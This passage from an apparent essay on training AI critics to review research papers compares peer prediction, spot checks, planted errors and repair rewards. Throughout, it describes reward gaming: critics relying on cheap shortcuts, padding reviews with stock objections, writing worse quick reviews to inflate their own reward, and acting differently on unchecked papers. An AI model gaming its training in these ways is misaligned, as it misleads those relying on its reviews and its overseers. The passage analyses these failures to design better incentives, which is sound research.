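If the model gets 90% of each right, the score is 0.8. This score would poorly distinguish deep from shallow agreement between reviews, because naming the same dataset already reveals the answer.

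The 2026 tests omit two manipulations that matter for critics. One is padding a review with plausible stock objections. The tests add empty filler, rephrase the text, or make its opinions more positive, negative, hedged or extreme, but a critic who lists thirty common faults is more likely to mention whatever B mentions. In theory, a good predictor would give such a list little weight because it contains so little information about the particular paper, but whether a real language model does so is an empirical question.

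The other is coordination. Each test changes one review and leaves the other unchanged, so it would not measure how well two reviews that are only about baselines predict each other.

### Conditioning on a quick AI review

GEM-S accepts any text as a synopsis, so an organiser could replace the abstract with a quick AI review of the whole paper. Critics would then earn a reward only for agreement that the quick review doesn't predict. The organiser wouldn't have to list the signals to be discounted, or even know what they are. If a turn of phrase makes copies of a model flag a paper, another copy writing the quick review will probably flag it too, and the reward for that objection will mostly disappear.

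The running example gives an idea of how well this could work. Assume that the abstract reveals nothing about leaks or baselines, that each quick review notes correctly in 98% of cases whether a baseline is missing, and that the misreadings are independent. Two critics' verdicts then share this much information, in bits:

| The predictor also sees | Both critics go by the baseline | Both critics read the code |
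|---|---|---|
| The abstract | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| One quick review | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Three quick reviews | 0.004 | 0.09 |

When the predictor has only the abstract, the shortcut is worth about eight times as much as reading the code. Adding one quick review makes reading the code worth more, but the effort it takes could easily outweigh the difference. The shortcut keeps some value because the quick review occasionally misreads a table, and two critics who read it correctly then agree on something the predictor didn't expect. Three quick reviews remove nearly all of that value. If the reviews came from copies of one model, their misreadings wouldn't be independent, so extra copies would correct fewer of them. But if the critics are copies of that model too, they will tend to make the same mistakes as the quick review, so the predictor can use that review to anticipate them.

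These figures assume that the quick review always comments on the baseline. If the quick review stops after five points, a sixth obvious objection still gets full reward, so an organiser should ask for a long list. The quick review should also come from a separate model that doesn't change during training. If the critic in training wrote its own quick reviews, it could increase its reward by making them worse, because the full review would then have more to add.

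### When the quick objection is right

A quick objection can be correct, and it can even be the most important thing to say about a paper, but the reward counts it as already known whether or not it is correct or important.

How much a critic loses depends on how reliable the quick review usually is. Suppose the quick review includes the objection that a baseline is missing, and careful reviewers agree with such objections 95% of the time. A critic who confirms the objection might raise the predicted chance that B also confirms it from 95% to 98%, which earns ln(0.98 / 0.95) ≈ 0.03 if B does. If careful reviewers agree only 60% of the time, confirming the objection might raise that chance from 60% to 95%, which earns 0.46 if B confirms it. Rejecting the objection might raise the chance that B rejects it from 40% to 95%, which earns 0.86 if B does. The mechanism would therefore still reward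 critics for sorting out doubtful objections, including the quick review's mistakes, but would give them little reward for confirming objections that are almost always right.

A critic wouldn't lose anything by mentioning points the quick review had already raised, but it would have little reason to. During training, even a slight penalty on length could teach an AI critic to leave them out. For instance, if the quick review already asked whether the authors had reported all their measures, critics could stop asking this routine question, which would have exposed one of Litvak's deletions.

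Measures that directly discount common comments have a similar drawback. *EGTR-Review* (2026), which presents a system for generating reviews, uses one called ITF-IDF. It penalises comments that recur within one paper's review or across many papers. If half the papers in a batch lack a baseline, a critic who correctly points this out every time will score worse than one who makes a different false accusation against each paper. Conditioning on a quick review is less crude, because a false accusation earns a reward only if it helps predict what another critic wrote.

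An organiser could attach the quick review to the finished critique, so that authors and editors also see the obvious objections. But they would have to judge how serious those objections are, and the critic who knows how serious they are may have earned its reward for a different comment.

The division between quick and careful work will also move as AI models improve. If a quick AI review can find the leak, the reward for reporting it shrinks, as does the reward for reporting the baseline. This makes sense if the organiser only wants to avoid rewarding what a quick AI review can provide. But the quick review's claim about the leak may be wrong, and someone still has to open the code to check.

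## How much checking against verified errors is needed?

Conditional rewards and quick reviews lower the value of a shortcut, but the organiser still does not know whether a paper has a leak. If a trusted person checks the code of some papers, the organiser can reward critics for being right about those. Gao and colleagues worked out how many spot checks a scheme needs, and whether rewarding agreement on the remaining papers reduces that number.

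In their scheme, critics submit a verdict on every paper. With probability p, the organiser obtains a trusted verdict on the same paper and scores the critic against it. Otherwise the critic receives a fixed payment W, whatever verdict they submitted. The trusted verdict can contain random mistakes, as a teaching assistant's mark does, provided it isn't biased.

For the checked papers, Gao and colleagues borrow the Dasgupta-Ghosh subtraction and put the trusted verdict in the peer's place:

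reward for a checked report = (1 if it matches the trusted verdict, 0 otherwise) − (1 if the critic's verdict on one paper matches the trusted verdict on an unrelated paper, 0 otherwise).

As before, a critic who gives the same answer to everything earns nothing on average.

### The minimum rate

Let c be the cost of effort, H the average reward for an honest report when the organiser checks it, and L the average reward for the best report a critic can make without effort. Working is worthwhile if

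p × H + (1 − p) × W − c ≥ p × L + (1 − p) × W.

The fixed payment appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

p ≥ c / (H − L).

In the running example, suppose the trusted verdicts are free of errors. A critic who reads the code is right about the leak 80% of the time and matches the verdict on an unrelated paper half the time, so H is 0.30. A critic who goes by the baseline is right 59.6% of the time, so L is 0.096. If reading the code costs 0.05 points, the organiser has to check

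0.05 / 0.204 ≈ 25% of reports.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the other critics do. Reading the code is the best choice even if they all take the shortcut, so there is no tipping point.

The share of reports that must be checked depends on how well the checks separate the two kinds of critic. If the trusted person is right 90% of the time and errs at random, the share rises to about 31%. It rises much further if leaks are rare. If 5% of papers have leaks, and leaks are unrelated to baselines, the gap between H and L shrinks to 0.057 points and the organiser has to check 88% of reports. A trusted person who skims the results table is a worse problem than one who errs at random, because the checks then reward the shortcut.

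### Why does paying for agreement raise the rate?

Under flat pay, three-quarters of the reports in the example earn a payment that has nothing to do with their content. It seems wasteful not to use them, and an organiser might expect to need fewer checks by paying for agreement on the unchecked reports. The critics' average rewards would then be

everyone reads the code: 0.30 × p + 0.18 × (1 − p) − 0.05

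everyone goes by the baseline: 0.096 × p + 0.461 × (1 − p).

The first overtakes the second only when p reaches about 68%. Even then the shortcut remains an equilibrium, because a critic who is the only one to read the code earns just 0.058 points on the unchecked papers. The shortcut stops being an equilibrium when p reaches about 75%.

Gao and colleagues proved that this pattern is general in a paper subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". Their Theorem 3 compares two checking rates. The first is the rate at which honest work becomes every critic's best choice under flat pay. The second is the rate at which the truthful equilibrium becomes Pareto dominant when the organiser pays for agreement on unchecked reports. If the theorem's condition holds, the second rate is at least as high as the first for any cost of effort.

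The example shows why. Under flat pay, the checks have to outweigh only the effort that the shortcut saves. When unchecked reports earn a reward for agreement, the checks also have to outweigh the 0.28 points by which that reward favours the shortcut.

The condition is that, when there are no checks and effort is free, the shortcut is an equilibrium and rewards every critic at least as much as honesty does. Gao and colleagues confirmed this for the universal schemes in twelve earlier papers, including output agreement and the Dasgupta-Ghosh reward. They assumed that all critics see the cheap signal identically and that each of its values is equally likely. They argue that such a signal is easy to find because critics could compute one from an item's description. For schemes in which critics also report predictions, the result requires a scoring rule that treats all answers alike.

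The theorem is about guarantees, but an organiser might accept something weaker. At a checking rate of 10%, flat pay fails completely in the example, because the checks add only 0.02 points to the reward for working, less than the 0.05 needed to make up for the effort. With agreement pay on the other 90%, a group that starts honest has a reason to stay honest as long as fewer than about 17% of its members take the shortcut. Agreement pay may therefore be the better choice when checks are scarce, the rewards can't be increased, and the critics probably start out honest.

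The theorem also doesn't cover rewards that use information from outside the critics' reports, such as a separate system's reading of the results tables. If the organiser rewards only agreement beyond what that system found, the condition fails, and critics get a higher reward for honest reports than for the baseline shortcut, even without checks. But if the critics all base their reports on a feature the system doesn't record, the organiser again needs frequent checks.

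### Larger rewards, fewer checks

The minimum rate is a ratio, so an organiser can lower it by raising the reward. Gao and colleagues assume that rewards cost the organiser nothing, which is reasonable for grades, badges and training scores, and that trusted verdicts are the only expense. The example then gives these checking rates:

| | Flat pay: honesty is best | Agreement pay: honesty pays everyone more | Agreement pay: shortcut is no longer an equilibrium |
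|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 25% | 68% | 75% |
| All rewards ten times larger | 2.5% | 59% | 67% |
| Only rewards for checked reports ten times larger | 2.5% | 14% | 19% |

Under flat pay, the required checking rate falls in proportion as rewards rise. Under agreement pay, multiplying every reward barely helps, because it also raises the pay for taking the shortcut. The organiser still has to check about 58% of reports, however large the rewards, before everyone earns more by being honest. Raising only the rewards for checked reports works much better, but still requires more checks than flat pay.

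People may not accept the stakes that very rare checks require. A tenfold increase would raise the earlier price of $180 a point to $1,800. An honest critic who is wrong about a fifth of all papers would lose that amount on about one checked paper in ten. The theory assumes that critics care only about their average reward, and few reviewers are that indifferent to risk.

### A course and a tree of graders

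A scheme of this kind has run in a real course. Gao and colleagues report that James Wright, Chris Thornton and Kevin Leyton-Brown introduced a peer-grading system in 2015 that combined trusted marks with a constant reward for unchecked work, and found that it worked effectively over three years of a large class. Wright and Leyton-Brown are also two of the three people who proved the theorem, so the designers were judging their own scheme. A course is also a favourable setting, because students care about their grades and teaching assistants can mark any essay in a reasonable time, whereas an expert needs much longer to trace a data leak.

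Luca de Alfaro and colleagues proposed a different use of trusted marks in the same year, with graders arranged in a tree. Trusted marks give the top layer a reason to be honest, and peer prediction does the same for the layers below. If the top layer has enough incentive, honesty is the only equilibrium.

Suppose the organiser scores each critic only against a critic one layer up. The top critics read the code because the organiser checks them. A critic in the next layer therefore has an honest peer, and earns 0.18 points by reading the code but only 0.058 by going by the baseline. The difference exceeds the 0.05 points of effort that reading takes, so this critic reads the code too, and the same reasoning applies to each layer below. Critics in a lower layer can't gain by all taking the shortcut, because none of them is scored against another. If each critic serves as the peer for ten others,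 a tree with three layers has 111 critics, and the organiser has to check only one of them.

This is a good reply to the pessimistic theorem, which assumes that the scheme treats all critics alike. However, a noisy peer separates honest from lazy critics by only 0.122 points, compared with 0.204 for a trusted verdict, so the lower layers need higher stakes than the top one. Critics also have to know which layer they are in and believe that the layer above is honest.

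When the critics are AI models, one trained model can't safely fill every layer. If the same update changes the top and bottom layers, a shortcut learned at the bottom also spreads to the critics above. To avoid this, a developer could train the top critic on verified papers, freeze it, and use it as the peer for a second model. The second model would still learn to repeat any mistakes the frozen critic makes consistently.

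### What does a spot check do for an AI critic?

The fixed payment matters to a person, who has to decide whether to work before knowing which reports the organiser will check, but it has no effect on an AI critic in training. When every response gets the same reward, the training algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Training with spot checks and a fixed reward is therefore the same as training only on the checked papers.

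The question is therefore how many papers to check, rather than what share of them. It takes about 40 checked papers to show that reading the code scores better than going by the baseline, using the earlier criterion that the standard deviation of a critic's average score must fall to half the difference being measured. Larger rewards don't reduce this number, because they amplify the noise as well as the difference. A real training run would need many more papers, because the model also has to learn how to find leaks.

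The model then has to behave on unchecked papers as it did on the checked ones. Gao and colleagues assume this when they let each critic apply one strategy to every item. Random checking makes the assumption plausible for people, but for an AI model it depends on how the model generalises. If all the checked papers share a visible feature, such as their field, the model may learn to read the code for papers with that feature and rely on the results table for the rest.

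The check must also be able to catch omissions. In the example, the organiser asks every critic about leaks. But in an open-ended review, a critic who mentions only the missing baseline has said nothing false, so a trusted person who judges only whether each comment is correct will approve the review. To penalise the omission, the organiser has to know what the critic should have found.

### Can planted errors serve as the trusted verdict?

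An organiser who inserts an error into a paper knows what a careful critic should find. Litvak and Nguyen and colleagues used planted errors to test existing reviewers, and the same papers could supply a training reward. Planting errors would avoid most of the work that makes verified errors scarce, because changing a line of code takes far less time than finding a mistake in someone else's.

Paying only for planted errors found would encourage long lists of guesses. The organiser can't simply fine critics for every other comment, since the paper may contain genuine errors that nobody planted. One way around this is to have the critic review both versions of the paper, in separate sessions:

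reward = (1 if the critic reports the error in the altered paper, 0 otherwise) − (1 if the critic reports it in the original, 0 otherwise).

A critic who writes "possible data leakage" about every paper earns nothing. A critic who infers a leak from the missing baseline also earns nothing, because the baseline is missing from both versions. If a critic who reads the code reports the leak in 80% of altered papers and wrongly reports it in 20% of originals, the pair earns 0.60 points, or 0.30 per review. If the effort is equivalent to 0.05 points, a human critic would need checks on about 17% of reviews, compared with 25% for ordinary spot checks. An AI critic that keeps no memory between sessions couldn't recognise the second version from having read the first.

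The main doubt is whether planted errors resemble natural ones. Someone who changes a number in a table usually leaves the old number in the abstract or discussion, so a critic can find the error by looking for mismatches. A natural data leak creates no such mismatch, because the inflated accuracy in the table, abstract and conclusion all comes from the same faulty analysis. A critic rewarded for finding altered numbers might learn to use mismatches as a new shortcut, becoming very good at comparing passages without ever learning to open the code.

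Alharbi's test gives this worry some support, since simply telling models to compare numbers and claims across a paper raised the detection rate. Nguyen and colleagues also checked their planted errors by hand and found that some weren't clearly errors.

Planting a more realistic leak takes more work. The organiser would introduce the fault into the code, rerun the analysis and update every number that depends on it, so that the altered paper is as consistent as a naturally flawed one. This is feasible only where code and data are available and the analysis runs quickly, which excludes many papers. It also reproduces only the kinds of error the organiser thinks to plant.

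The share of papers that contain errors matters too. If half of the training papers have leaks, a critic that is right about 80% of both leaky and sound papers will be correct in four out of five accusations. If only 5% of real papers have leaks and the critic's accuracy stays the same, about one accusation in six will be correct. A developer could include more unaltered papers in training, but would then need some assurance that those papers are sound.

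### Paying for repairs

An organiser can avoid asking an expert about each criticism by planting errors. Alternatively, they can give the criticism to whoever produced the work, let them act on it, and reward the critic if the result is better.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, trained critics of mathematical solutions in this way. They started from a failure that resembles the cheap-signal problem. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on about 10,000 critiques written by a larger model, keeping only those with correct verdicts. On problems from a 2025 US mathematics competition, the share of correct verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the original model used the critiques to revise its solutions, its success rate rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Many of the critiques offered vague suggestions or restated the problem, so the critic could often tell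 that a solution was wrong without helping to correct it.

They therefore added a term for successful repairs:

reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, 0 otherwise) + λ × (share of revised solutions that reach the known answer).

The second term counts only when the solution was wrong and the critic said so. The solver makes eight revisions for each critique. To save computation, Tang and colleagues trained for 600 steps with λ = 0, which rewards only verdicts, and then for 300 steps with λ = 1. For comparison, they ran the last 300 steps without the repair term. The table shows the solver's success rates, in per cent, after one round of criticism and revision.

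| Critic's training | 2025 competition | 2024 competition | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| 600 steps, verdicts only | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| 300 more steps, verdicts only | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| 300 more steps, verdicts and repairs | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The evidence for the repair term itself is modest. It accounts for 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points of the improvement, most of which came from rewarding correct verdicts, the ordinary use of an answer key. With a second model that started with much stronger reasoning ability, success after the repair stage rose from 55.1% to 56.3% on the 2025 problems but fell very slightly on the other two sets.

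Training on outcomes made the critics more specific. After training, the Qwen critic's score on a test of finding the wrong step in a solution rose from 49.7 to 68.0, although the training didn't include labels for which steps were wrong. Its critiques also grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500.

A generic objection can still score points under this formula. If "check your algebra" leads the solver to the right answer in 20% of its revisions, the critic receives 0.20 points for repairs on top of the point for its verdict. The training algorithm limits this by sampling eight critiques of the same solution and reinforcing the ones that score above their average. If the model sometimes writes a critique that identifies the faulty step and leads to the right answer in 70% of revisions, that critique will therefore displace the generic one.

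An even easier way to help the solver is to tell it the answer. Tang and colleagues removed critiques that did this from their fine-tuning data, but the reward does not penalise such critiques.

### Can "are you sure?" earn the reward?

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCrit*, designed a repair reward specifically to discourage generic feedback. Their task is to decide whether a post with a picture and a caption is sarcastic. One model drafts an answer, a critic comments, and the first model revises. For its comments, the critic receives

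- +1 if a wrong draft becomes right;
- −1 if a right draft becomes wrong;
- 0 if the revision changes nothing.

Two further terms reward the critic, one for using the required format and the other for giving higher scores to correct drafts. Removing the repair term lowered the final F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 83.1 to 82.6 on one test set and from 80.7 to 79.4 on another. Removing the term for accurate scores had a similar effect.

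Because the task has only two answers, the average of this repair reward equals the accuracy of the revisions minus the accuracy of the drafts. When the drafting model revised without any feedback, accuracy on the first test set fell from 82.5% to 79.0%, so an empty comment that only prompted another attempt would receive an average reward of about −0.035. With the trained critic, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 84.0%, an average reward of +0.015.

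So this reward does penalise generic feedback, at least with this drafting model. But the task requires little of a critic. There are only two possible answers, so "your conclusion is wrong" is enough to correct the draft, and the critic can earn the full point without giving a reason. Correcting a research paper takes more than knowing that something in it is wrong.

Whether an empty objection earns anything also depends on who receives it, as another experiment shows by accident. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained the model that responds to criticism and left the criticism itself to fixed templates. These challenge the answer, ask for verification or express approval, and contain no information about the question. The model answers a science question, reads one of these comments and answers again. Its reward is

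- +1 for correcting a wrong answer;
- +0.6 for keeping a right one;
- −0.1 for staying wrong;
- −1 for abandoning a right answer.

For a model with 9 billion parameters, average accuracy after the comment rose from 45.4% to 55.6% across three benchmarks in chemistry, biology and earth science. Rewarding only the final answer left accuracy almost unchanged (45.0%), since a model that corrected itself gets the same reward as one that was right all along. Distinguishing the four cases raised accuracy to 50.1%, and the particular weights raised it to 51.2%. The rest of the gain came from giving more weight to the second answer and from an additional model that makes the final choice.

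Before training, the templates led the 9-billion-parameter model to correct 2.8% of its answers and spoil 2.7%. After training, and without the additional model, it corrected 8.1% and spoiled 1.7%. Under ProCrit's rule, a critic that only sent these templates would have earned almost nothing from the untrained model and about 0.064 points per question from the trained one. That is over four times what ProCrit's own critic earned on sarcasm, though the tasks differ, so the comparison is only illustrative. Still, as a model gets better at re-examining its own work, a repair reward gives more credit for simply asking it to do so.

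A developer could correct for this by measuring what the same model achieves after a standard prompt to check its work:

reward = success rate after the critique − success rate after the standard prompt.

If the standard prompt repairs 30% of wrong solutions and a specific critique repairs 70%, the critique scores 0.40 points and "are you sure?" scores zero. This applies conditioning on a quick review to repairs. However, it doubles the number of revisions and still rewards a critic who gives away the answer.

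### A reward for reviewing real papers

These systems worked on questions with known answers. Su and colleagues trained InternReviewer on actual conference papers, and had to do without a test of whether its criticisms were right. Its reward is a sum of four parts:

reward = similarity to a human review + format + use of the search tool + citations.

A model scores the similarity term from −2 to 2 by comparing the generated review with a human's review of the same paper. The format term checks length and section headings. The search term gives a full point for a moderate number of literature searches. The citation terms check that the reference list matches the citations in the text and that each cited paper appeared in the search results, with a one-point penalty if any did not.

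Fabricated references had been common, and the citation check made them rare. But the check verifies only that a cited paper exists and that the model retrieved it. A review can still cite a real paper in support of a mistaken objection, or attach two real references to "more baselines are needed", without losing any reward.

The total reward, calculated from the reported scores, rose from about 0.05 to 3.97 during training. Only about 0.28 points of that increase, or 7%, came from greater similarity to human reviews, and nearly all the rest came from citations, format and searches. Human judges preferred InternReviewer's reviews to human ones in 85% of comparisons, but they also preferred the untrained base model's reviews in 80%. All the reported preference rates are multiples of five percentage points, which is consistent with 20 comparisons per system. If there were 20, the two models'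 results differ by only one comparison.

Generic objections can earn the similarity reward when human reviewers tend to raise them too. Su and colleagues gave the model only the main text of each paper, without appendices or code, so a critic trained this way could not do the slow work of tracing a leak like the one in the running example. It would also earn little reward for reporting a leak that the human reviewer had missed.

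### When nobody can test the repair

An organiser could extend repair rewards quite directly to some research claims. Suppose a critic reports that 300 test examples also appear in the training set. Someone removes them, retrains the model and finds that its accuracy falls from 94% to 81%. This confirms the objection without relying on a reviewer's judgement.

The result in this case got worse, so a rule that rewards critics when the work improves needs a careful definition of "improves". A reward based on the paper's headline accuracy would penalise the critic for finding the leak. It makes more sense to ask the critic for a prediction, such as "accuracy will drop by more than five points without these examples", and to reward the critic if the rerun confirms it. Critics would still need a reason to choose consequential predictions over safe ones, perhaps a larger reward when the main conclusion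 changes.

A test of this kind treats generic objections fairly because the reward depends on how much an objection turns out to matter, not on how obvious it was. "There is no baseline" would fit many papers, so conditioning on a quick review would give it almost no reward. But if someone runs the baseline and it beats the paper's new method, the objection has overturned the paper's main claim and deserves a large reward. If the new method wins easily, the objection was valid but made little difference.

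If a human or AI judge decides whether the revised paper is better, most of this advantage disappears. Almost any paper looks a little better with another experiment and a longer discussion of limitations, so a critic could earn a steady reward by always requesting them. The judge may also notice the same surface features as the critic.

Reruns also take a lot of computing. With eight critiques of each solution and eight revisions for each critique, RefCritic's method can require 64 attempts at a single problem. That is practical for competition mathematics, but repeating an hour-long analysis 64 times would take 64 hours of computing for one paper in one training step. Planted errors could reduce the computing needed, because the organiser already has the original paper and can compare a proposed correction with it instead of rerunning the analysis.

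Many objections have no practical test. Nobody can rerun a ten-year clinical trial to see whether a different control group would have changed its result, and no computation can settle whether a questionnaire measures loneliness or shyness. Even in mathematics, Tang and colleagues excluded proofs from their training problems and kept questions whose final answers a program could compare. ReCrit has the same restriction, and Xu, Zhou and colleagues say that open-ended tasks would need stronger judges. When an objection can't be tested, an organiser has to rely on an expert's judgement for spot checks, and on agreement among the critics for whatever the expert has no time to read.
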